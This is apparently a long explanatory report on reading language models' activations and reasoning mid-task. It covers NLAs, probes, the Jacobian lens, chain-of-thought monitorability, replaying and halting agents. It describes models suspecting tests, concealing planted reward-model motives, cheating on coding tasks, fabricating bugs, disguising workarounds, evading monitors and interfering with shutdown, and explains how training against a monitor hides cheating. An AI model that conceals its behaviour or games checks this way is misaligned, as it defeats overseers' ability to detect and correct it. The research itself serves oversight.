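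The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim in the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. Repeated claims were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs across neighboring tokens. By this standard, the references to Russian that persisted through a long English message are better evidence than the mention of deception at the single token where Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because neighboring activations come from nearly the same text and a verbalizer prone to a particular error can repeat it at each one.

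Another check uses the reconstructor, the half of the NLA that turns a description back into an activation. The researchers deleted one claim at a time from the description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim made it worse than deleting a false one did, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

These measurements cover only claims about the text. A claim that the model wants to mislead a grader can't be compared with any passage, and the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower. Changing the description can help test them. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty", the model gave more odd numbers.

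The Jacobian lens produces single words, so its readings contain fewer claims that could be false. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a check in which a user reports taking Tylenol and no longer feeling pain. When the dose was 1,000 mg, a normal amount, the lens showed "safe" and "safely" before the model had finished reading the message. When the researchers changed the dose to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". Only the number had changed, so the words must have depended on it.

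### Whether a model suspects a test

Safety testers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 decided not to threaten the engineer who planned to shut it down. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions of that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

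Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader model found a reference to a test in any of the tokens' descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

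The NLA indicated awareness of being tested at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 16% of runs on a test for destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the NLA flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training.

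The researchers then took a vector associated with being tested and either added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

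All this would be hard to explain if the verbalizer were inventing the suspicion. But a rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 26% of the time. The method flags a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the rate is very sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand falsely mentioned a test, independently of the others, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts. At one in a hundred, it would flag 39%.

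The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it in writing. The written remark takes up only a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss it. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the remark didn't mention a test. An auditor who follows the advice to look for repeated themes can therefore discard a true finding.

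OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of test awareness based only on what models write. In simulated versions of internal coding tasks, Astra expressed such awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's models also have suspicions that they don't write down, as the NLA suggests Claude does, these figures are too low.

Tests with the Jacobian lens provide some evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. During safety evaluations, the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's output. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

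### Models with a planted motive

Researchers can also test a reading on a model that someone has trained to have a hidden motive, because they know what the reading should show. The auditing benchmark in the NLA research uses the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that adds chocolate to recipes. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. One of these biases, a dislike of advice to see a doctor, could do more harm than adding chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

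An AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question this model and inspect its activations. To succeed, it had to show that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Auditors with an NLA succeeded far more often than those without one, but still in a minority of attempts. In a typical success, the auditor prompted one of the habits and then found NLA descriptions that called it an example of known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, which never appeared in the NLA's training text, so the NLA presumably got the name from the altered model's weights.

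Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them. They didn't reliably help the auditor.

The result depended on which layer of the model Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read. The successful NLA used a layer just before the midpoint. The output of NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer could have missed the common cause. The scoring may also have favored the NLA a little. The researchers added a clause to an earlier grading guide giving more credit for evidence from inside the model, then adjusted the guide until verdicts based on it matched their own on 22 reports. The earlier guide undervalued such evidence, but the change helps any tool that produces it.

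When auditors could search the text from the first stage of training, they often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further advantage.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the same altered model. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word made the top 25 for a version of the model without the hidden motive. They also tried the lens on a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked this model for a program to check credit card numbers, a task with no test to cheat on, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the reply began.

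The second result shows how a reading can be right about a model but misleading about its current task. These words distinguished the altered versions from a normal one, but they don't prove that this reply was deceptive. They were also present in a version that had read documents about cheating but hadn't yet practiced it, so they may partly reflect a subject the model had learned about.

### Predicting the outcome from activations

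A probe's output is narrower than an NLA's, so it's easier to score. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would refuse a harmful request or comply with it. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, had the model reply at that point and used the benchmark's grader to label the reply safe or unsafe. The probe took as input the activation at the end of the last sentence, while other methods used the text of the reasoning.

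Their main measure, F1, combines two shares, the share of predicted refusals that really were refusals and the share of actual refusals that the method found. These are the percentages for s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of harmful requests:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Best text reader | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 27 | 52 | 69 |
| SORRY-Bench | 24 | 52 | 71 |
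| HarmBench | 33 | 65 | 74 |

The text readers in this comparison were classifiers and a small OpenAI model. In a separate test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The text can also mislead a reader. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

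After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could also predict whether a reply that came up to 50 sentences later would be safe.

The probe's advantage over text was less clear on some models. On two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the probe again had the highest F1 on StrongReject, but F1 depends on the cutoff a method uses to separate safe from unsafe. When Chan and colleagues scored the methods across all possible cutoffs, a text classifier roughly matched the probe on one of these models and beat it by 61 to 54 on the other.

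A probe may also fail on inputs that differ from its training examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a model's reasoning was correct. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They trained probes on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles), then tested them on all of these and on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model were:

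| Training problems | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes worked well on each other's problems, but the GSM8K probe was only slightly better than chance on logic puzzles. A probe can also rank answers well but give inaccurate probabilities. The logic probe was the best at ranking AIME answers, but its probabilities were off by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME. An operator who stops the model whenever the probe gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct could stop it on many wrong answers.

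On familiar problems, these predictions were useful before the model had written an answer. A tenth of the way through the text leading up to an answer, their accuracy was about 14 points below its peak of 79%. Zhang and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning when a probe indicated that the current answer was probably right. This cut token use by up to 24% without making the model's answers less accurate.

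They conclude that the model has information about its own correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. The probe might instead be recognizing hard problems, on which wrong answers are more common. Either way, accurate prediction doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, a limit of probes that Gurnee and colleagues also point out. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher would have to change the activation and see whether the model stopped sooner or rechecked its answer.

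### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but never mentions the hint, its reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied such tests to reasoning models and found that the models often didn't mention the hints they had used. Chan and colleagues cite this work as one of several studies that found long written reasoning unfaithful.

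An unfaithful explanation can still help a monitor. If a coding agent writes that it could edit the tests and then gives a false reason for doing so, the monitor has enough evidence to step in. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes explaining an answer from providing useful evidence about it, which is called monitorability.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. In intervention tests, the researchers change the input, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model's answer. In process tests, the problem has few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor has to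 identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a version in which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer.

The main score is based on how often the monitor is right in each direction:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores zero because its TNR is zero.

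These scores depend on how much the model writes and on whether it ever misbehaves. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the tests on a diffusion language model and found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though its reasoning was shorter. But the diffusion model never misbehaved on the only outcome test available, so that test could not show whether the monitor would catch misbehavior.

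When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, scores from reading Astra's reasoning were lower at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and more often writes almost none. In some tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar, longer lengths. It remained in others, including health questions to which testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

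On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the rules, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. For example, in the health test with a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's, so some of the information missing from its reasoning was in the answer.

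Some changes in a score had causes outside the model. In a test of whether an agent obtained permission before acting, most of the monitor's apparent mistakes came from faults in the evaluation. For example, approval sometimes came in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could. The argument that a model must write out its reasoning on hard enough problems still holds, but it now applies to fewer problems. In tests that pushed the models to evade monitoring, Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its reasoning and avoiding detection. However, OpenAI reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, which makes each missed case less likely to matter but doesn't make the written reasoning a better record.

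### Asking the model itself

A person who has paused a model can also ask it what it was doing, but the reply may be wrong, as it was when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the model can use the whole conversation to draw conclusions it hadn't drawn earlier, and that it may not answer honestly.

Jack Lindsey's 2025 introspection experiments checked models' reports about their internal states against a known fact. He added a concept directly to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The models could sometimes name the concept.

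Gurnee and colleagues adapted this experiment for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, it later reported lightning as the implanted thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the edit hadn't just made the word more likely everywhere.

Adding only the J-space part of a concept's activation pattern led to correct reports almost as often as adding the lens direction. Adding the rest of the pattern rarely did, even at several times the strength. Since the J-space holds only a small fraction of an activation, the model may be unable to report most of what it is computing.

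A model's confident report of an implanted thought also doesn't show that anyone implanted one. When the researchers implanted nothing but started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an implanted thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. The report may therefore have been accurate about something in the model's activations, even though the claim about an implanted thought was false.

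In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between two options and began its reply with the one it normally rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more so than when they began with its preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it normally rejected, with no sign of an objection in the reply.

The same researchers tried to improve a model's behavior by changing what it would say if someone interrupted it. They ran 10,000 tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5's training environments, stopped each at a random turn and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reply using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reply without being shown the principles. They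 call this counterfactual reflection training, because they don't interrupt the model with such questions when they test it afterward.

One test used 27 records of agents that had failed to find a software bug and created a fake one. The model had to summarize the work so far. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant openly admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting it as real. The other test used 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive a user. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

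After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the lens before the model replied. Removing those directions raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its level before training, but left the original model's score unchanged. On the role-play test, removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that effect did not come from the new training.

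These results support the idea that a model uses some of the same activations to explain itself and to choose its actions. But they also make later answers harder to interpret, because if someone pauses the trained model and asks about honesty, it will tend to give the kind of answer it learned to give. The model's behavior in the two tests is better evidence than its answers that the training worked.

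### Training against a reading

That problem becomes more serious when developers penalize a model for what a reading shows. Suppose a model cheats on 100 out of 1,000 coding tasks and writes about it in 80 of those cases. A monitor catches all 80, and the developers train the model with a penalty for being caught. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. If it stops cheating in 40 of the 80 cases and keeps cheating without writing about it in the other 40, the monitor will find no cheating, even though the model still cheats on 60 tasks, including the 20 it never wrote about.

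The same can happen to a probe. Suppose two numbers in an activation both indicate that the model is about to cheat, and the probe reads only the first. Training that lowers the probe's score can push the first number to zero while later layers learn to use the second. The probe's score then stays low even when the second number indicates that the model is about to cheat.

This is why Korbak and colleagues value reasoning that developers haven't graded directly. But training can change ungraded reasoning too. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but that reasoning still became harder to monitor. The company is still investigating why Astra became better at controlling its reasoning, and has found that this ability grew along with the ability to work without writing.

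Developers can also train models to make their reasoning more informative instead of cleaner. In the example, a developer could reward the model when a monitor correctly tells whether it cheated, even when it did. The model would then lose the reward if it wrote nothing. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops three training methods meant to make the effects of input changes easier to find in the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested another method on the three sets of harmful requests that Chan and colleagues used. After training, two monitors that read the reasoning and a probe that read activations became better at predicting whether a reply would be safe. Unsafe replies became less common on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third.

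The improvement on the third set suggests that the monitors weren't doing better just because the model had become safer. The probe's improvement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the model computes the activation from the same written reasoning. If the model states its intention more clearly in the text, both the monitors and the probe will detect it more easily.

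## Whether a resumed run is the same run

Many checks on a mid-task reading involve stopping a run, changing something and letting the run continue. If the model then behaves differently, the researcher attributes the difference to the change. But the run might have gone differently without the change, because the hardware may round sums differently the second time, the world outside the model may have changed since the checkpoint, or the model may react to the interruption itself.

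### The order of addition

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an example with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, the first sum has too many digits to store, so the computer rounds it to $10^{20}$ and loses the 0.1.

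A forward pass consists largely of long sums, which a GPU adds in the same order each time unless the batch size changes. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers on a GPU with two processors. If one request is running alone, the processors split its sum between them and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests are running, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole sums, and the same request gets $((a+b)+c)+d$, whatever text the other requests contain.

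The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token the model picks. They matter when two tokens have almost the same score, as in an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) in which a recipe calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs" or "butter". Once the model has written either word, every later forward pass depends on it.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the sampler always took the highest-scoring token. The model still produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the variety therefore came from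 later points where the top tokens had nearly equal scores.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran requests alone and then alongside other requests. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none matched between that difference and the second.

Changing the hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token. In the usual two-byte number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model with 7 billion weights on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these settings. The standard deviation was almost zero in a four-byte format, which rounds far more finely but uses twice the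 memory.

Restoring a suspended request can also change the arithmetic. A serving engine may discard the key-value cache and recompute it from the tokens, which would give the same result in exact arithmetic. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that some attention kernels process cached and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, such a kernel uses three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, but only four if it processes all 128 together. This changes the order of the sums, so a request that the engine suspends for lack of memory may continue differently than if it had run uninterrupted.

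### The price of exact repetition

Engineers can make a model's replies repeatable by having it add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which they call batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies in its test were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 without them.

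The two main open-source serving engines soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the deterministic mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average. In the hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs without the mode and only one with it. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

As of late 2026, SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also covers sampled text. Each request can have its own seed, a number that fixes the sampler's random choices, so a user can collect varied replies and still repeat any of them. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* says that its equivalent mode is still in beta. An earlier edition of vLLM's documentation listed only two series of NVIDIA data-center GPUs, and the current one adds older NVIDIA models and hardware from AMD and Intel. It also lists the models the developers have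 tested. That list is worth checking because Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first implementation on several small models, and none gave batch-invariant results on their machines. They didn't test the model for which the developers claimed success.

Determinism can slow down a busy server. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of those requests needed an exactly repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text the fast way, then recomputes a short stretch of it in a fixed order. If the two results differ, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed correction.

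Zhao and colleagues instead keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every generation batch to the same size with dummy tokens. A step took 32.6 milliseconds with their system, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. They guarantee identical output only for the same hardware, software and number of GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that extends the guarantee to different GPU designs by limiting the kernels to one standard arithmetic operation. Without such a method, a run saved on one type of GPU may not continue the same way on another.

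### When looking changes the run

A hook that only copies an activation doesn't alter any number in the forward pass, but a researcher often has to run the model differently for the hook to work. Ordinary hooks don't run while a CUDA graph replays, so the researcher turns the graphs off. Zhao and colleagues explain that an engine with graphs pads a batch of 31 tokens to 32 to fit a recorded size, whereas without graphs it processes 31. If a kernel divides its sums differently for the two sizes, the model computes slightly different activations with the graphs off. Moving the job from a shared server to a private notebook changes more, because the batch size drops to one and the notebook may use other kernels.

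Turning on a deterministic mode after a failure has the same drawback. The mode makes future runs repeatable, but it may add numbers in a different order from the run that failed. On several generations of NVIDIA GPU, vLLM's deterministic mode also runs without PyTorch's compiler. As a result, a developer who turns on the mode to find a rare bug might never see it again.

It's safer to save the tokens than to count on generating them again, because small rounding differences can lead the model to a different reply. Someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it proposed a bad edit can feed it the recorded text and read the activations at that point. Rounding will still change the activations slightly, but the text will be the same. This method can't establish what the model would have done next, since it has to choose tokens again from that point on.

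### How many forks it takes

If the user forks the repair job with an added instruction and the fork succeeds, that success is only one of the outcomes the fork could have produced. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time from the original checkpoint and 80% of the time from the edited one. With one run of each, both succeed or both fail 56% of the time, and the original succeeds while the edited version fails 12% of the time. Even with ten runs of each, there is a 22% chance that the edited version succeeds no more often than the original.

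A standard calculation gives the number of runs that each version needs:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The total is nearly 160 runs. If each takes ten minutes, they add up to about 26 hours, although many can run in parallel. Distinguishing 60% from 70% would take about 350 runs of each version.

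Even with exact replay, it takes many runs to estimate an edit's success rate. If an unchanged fork always reproduces the original, then any difference after an edit must come from the edit. But the edit may have helped only because two options were almost equally likely, and the same instruction worded differently might have produced the other one.

### An email that has already gone out

Suppose the agent repairs auth.ts, publishes a new version of the software package that contains it, and emails the package's users. The user then discovers that the fix broke the login page and returns to the checkpoint before the edit. This restores the conversation and the files, but the package is still public and the email is still in people's inboxes.

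A resumed agent may also repeat an action it has already taken. LangChain warns that replaying a LangGraph checkpoint can call the same tools again. The simplest protection is to record each tool's result and, on replay, return that result instead of calling the tool. This fails if the agent crashes after taking an action, such as sending an email, but before recording the result.

An idempotency key, a unique label that the agent program attaches to a request, covers that gap. If the email service receives a second request with the same label, it returns the result of the first instead of sending another email. This works only if the service checks for duplicates. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, and that the agent's own records can't make up for the lack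 of such a check.

A restored language model may word the same email differently, and the program may then attach a new key. *ACRFence* (2026) presents a system that logs every irreversible tool call and, after a restore, has a language model compare each new call with the log. If only details such as a timestamp have changed, the system returns the recorded result. If the recipient or the amount is different, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. This prevents many accidental repeats, but it relies on a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing.

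None of this takes back the first email. To address that, developers borrow the saga from databases, in which every step has a compensating action that offsets it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that work this way. SagaLLM, from 2025, plans the compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent. In the example, the agent could withdraw the package and send a correction. People who have already installed the package would still have it. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the agent no longer has permission to withdraw the package.

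Holding the email back in the first place is safer. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which the system can undo, from outside effects, which it stages until a decision to release them. *Atomix* (2026) groups related tool calls into a transaction and settles it only once no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. Under such a system, the package and the email would wait until the repair had passed its checks. This only works if the agent doesn't need the effect to continue. For example, an agent that has to test the published package by downloading it must publish it first.

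To choose between these methods, the agent program needs information about which actions it can undo. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool declare whether it is read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the protocol has no direct way to declare which action reverses another, what the reversal would cost or how long it remains possible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

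### Five frameworks after a restart

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested whether popular agent frameworks meet their own guarantees about repeated actions. The basic test used a short workflow with an action that should happen once, such as a payment, and sometimes a step that waited for a person's approval. Khan interrupted or crashed the workflow, resumed it and counted how many times the action happened. Most of the tests used no language model, so a repeated action in those tests could only come from the framework.

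CrewAI's documentation says that it resumes without rerunning completed work, but it reran completed steps in Khan's tests. LlamaIndex Workflows reruns some steps by design and tells developers to make them safe to repeat. LangGraph can store the results of work that a developer marks as a task. It reused those results after a pause for approval, but repeated recorded work after Khan killed the process. No two of the frameworks Khan tested behaved alike, so a developer who moves a workflow from one to another may start sending duplicate payments without warning.

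A fault in LangGraph affects people who use forks to explore alternatives. When someone returned to an approval step they had already answered and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the second answer but acted on the first. A person who went back to see what would have happened after a "no" would have seen the consequences of "yes" again. The fault appeared in all five versions that Khan tried and, in further tests with live language models, in 40 out of 40 runs for each model.

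Approvals also failed when several processes responded to the same one at once. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the action, so a single approval could release a payment several times. Khan built a fix that lets one process claim the approval and rejects the others. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who hasn't yet released the test code, and it doesn't measure how often these faults occur in practice.

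### Reactions to an interruption

If a program halts a model between tokens and later resumes it with the same text, the model cannot detect the pause. It computes from its weights and the text, and neither records how much time has passed. The model can react to the pause only if the text changes, for example through a new instruction or a later timestamp in a tool's output.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied such changes in open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They had each model solve math and programming problems, then cut its reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the full length and had it continue from there with added text. The added text either ended the reasoning and required an answer, asked the model to hurry, or corrected the problem.

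Models that had to stop reasoning and answer immediately usually did better the later they were stopped. But when they were stopped early on hard problems, they kept reasoning inside the answer, which made it up to ten times as long as normal. In programming tasks, they sometimes reasoned in the code comments. Ending the reasoning early may therefore save very little time.

Asking models to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic", though they measured only how soon the reasoning ended.

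Corrections caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late. In the mathematics tests, the researchers altered a condition in a known problem and restored it partway through, so a model could reach the correct answer only by using the correction. Many models' reasoning questioned the correction instead. In one programming task, the user changed the range of a jury's scores from 0–$y$ to 1–$y$. The model's reasoning pointed out that this contradicted the original statement and went back and forth over which version was right. When corrections came at the 30% mark, roughly 80% of the errors that followed involved this kind of doubt.

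Adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, fixed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and helped somewhat on the harder tasks. This approach usually took fewer tokens than starting again. An attacker could presumably use the same sentences to make a false correction more convincing, so an operator would have to control who can insert them.

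These tests cover a single interruption of a single reply, without tools. Wu and colleagues expect the results to carry over to agents but haven't tested this. In the AGDebugger study, both successful participants had edited early messages, which fits the finding that late corrections are harder to incorporate.

### Whether models notice an edit

A researcher who forks a run by rewriting part of a model's reply assumes the model will treat the new text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless questions such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation, and afterwards asked the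 model whether someone else had written any of its text.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it abandoned the inserted position 49% of the time. It often did only one of the two, either returning to its usual preference while claiming the inserted text as its own, or identifying the text as foreign and following it anyway.

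With stronger prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning. But warning models also made them more suspicious of text that nobody had changed. Models rarely brought up tampering unless asked about it. When 14 models continued ordinary conversations in which the researchers had replaced a turn, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the change unprompted.

Longer agent records gave less consistent results. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of records in which an earlier turn showed it misbehaving, but there was no comparison with records of its own misbehavior, so it may have been rejecting the conduct rather than recognizing that it hadn't written the text. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding records it received, including most of its own successful ones. Some models were more likely to claim a record if the task had succeeded.

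When the researchers' testing program reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added hidden formatting tags to them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for thinking that the text wasn't its own, and its verdicts changed after the researchers removed the tags. A checkpoint can therefore contain every word of a conversation and still give the model a different input, if the program that saves and reloads it changes the formatting.

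Rewording the inserted reasoning with another model made Claude models much more likely to detect it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended more on which option the text argued for. This suggests that researchers testing a fork with changed reasoning can also run a control fork, in which the inserted text supports what the model was already going to do. If both forks depart from the original run, the insertion itself is part of the cause.

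## Whether a live system can be halted in time

In experiments on interrupted models, researchers choose the stopping point in advance, and stopping a few sentences late makes little difference. The operator of a live agent has to notice a problem and stop the agent before its next action. In July 2026, OpenAI had the means to stop the agents it was testing, but it did not begin doing so until six days after some of them had finished attacking Hugging Face. A learning agent can also come to avoid situations in which people stop it, and some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

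### A cheap check before a costly one

A person can't read along with every conversation on a busy service, so companies have software do it. A second language model can check everything, but this can double the cost if it is about as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe needs far less computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-weight model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Blum and colleagues showed that serving engines can also run such probes with very little delay.

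Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The table compares the probe they chose for further tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same requests:

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
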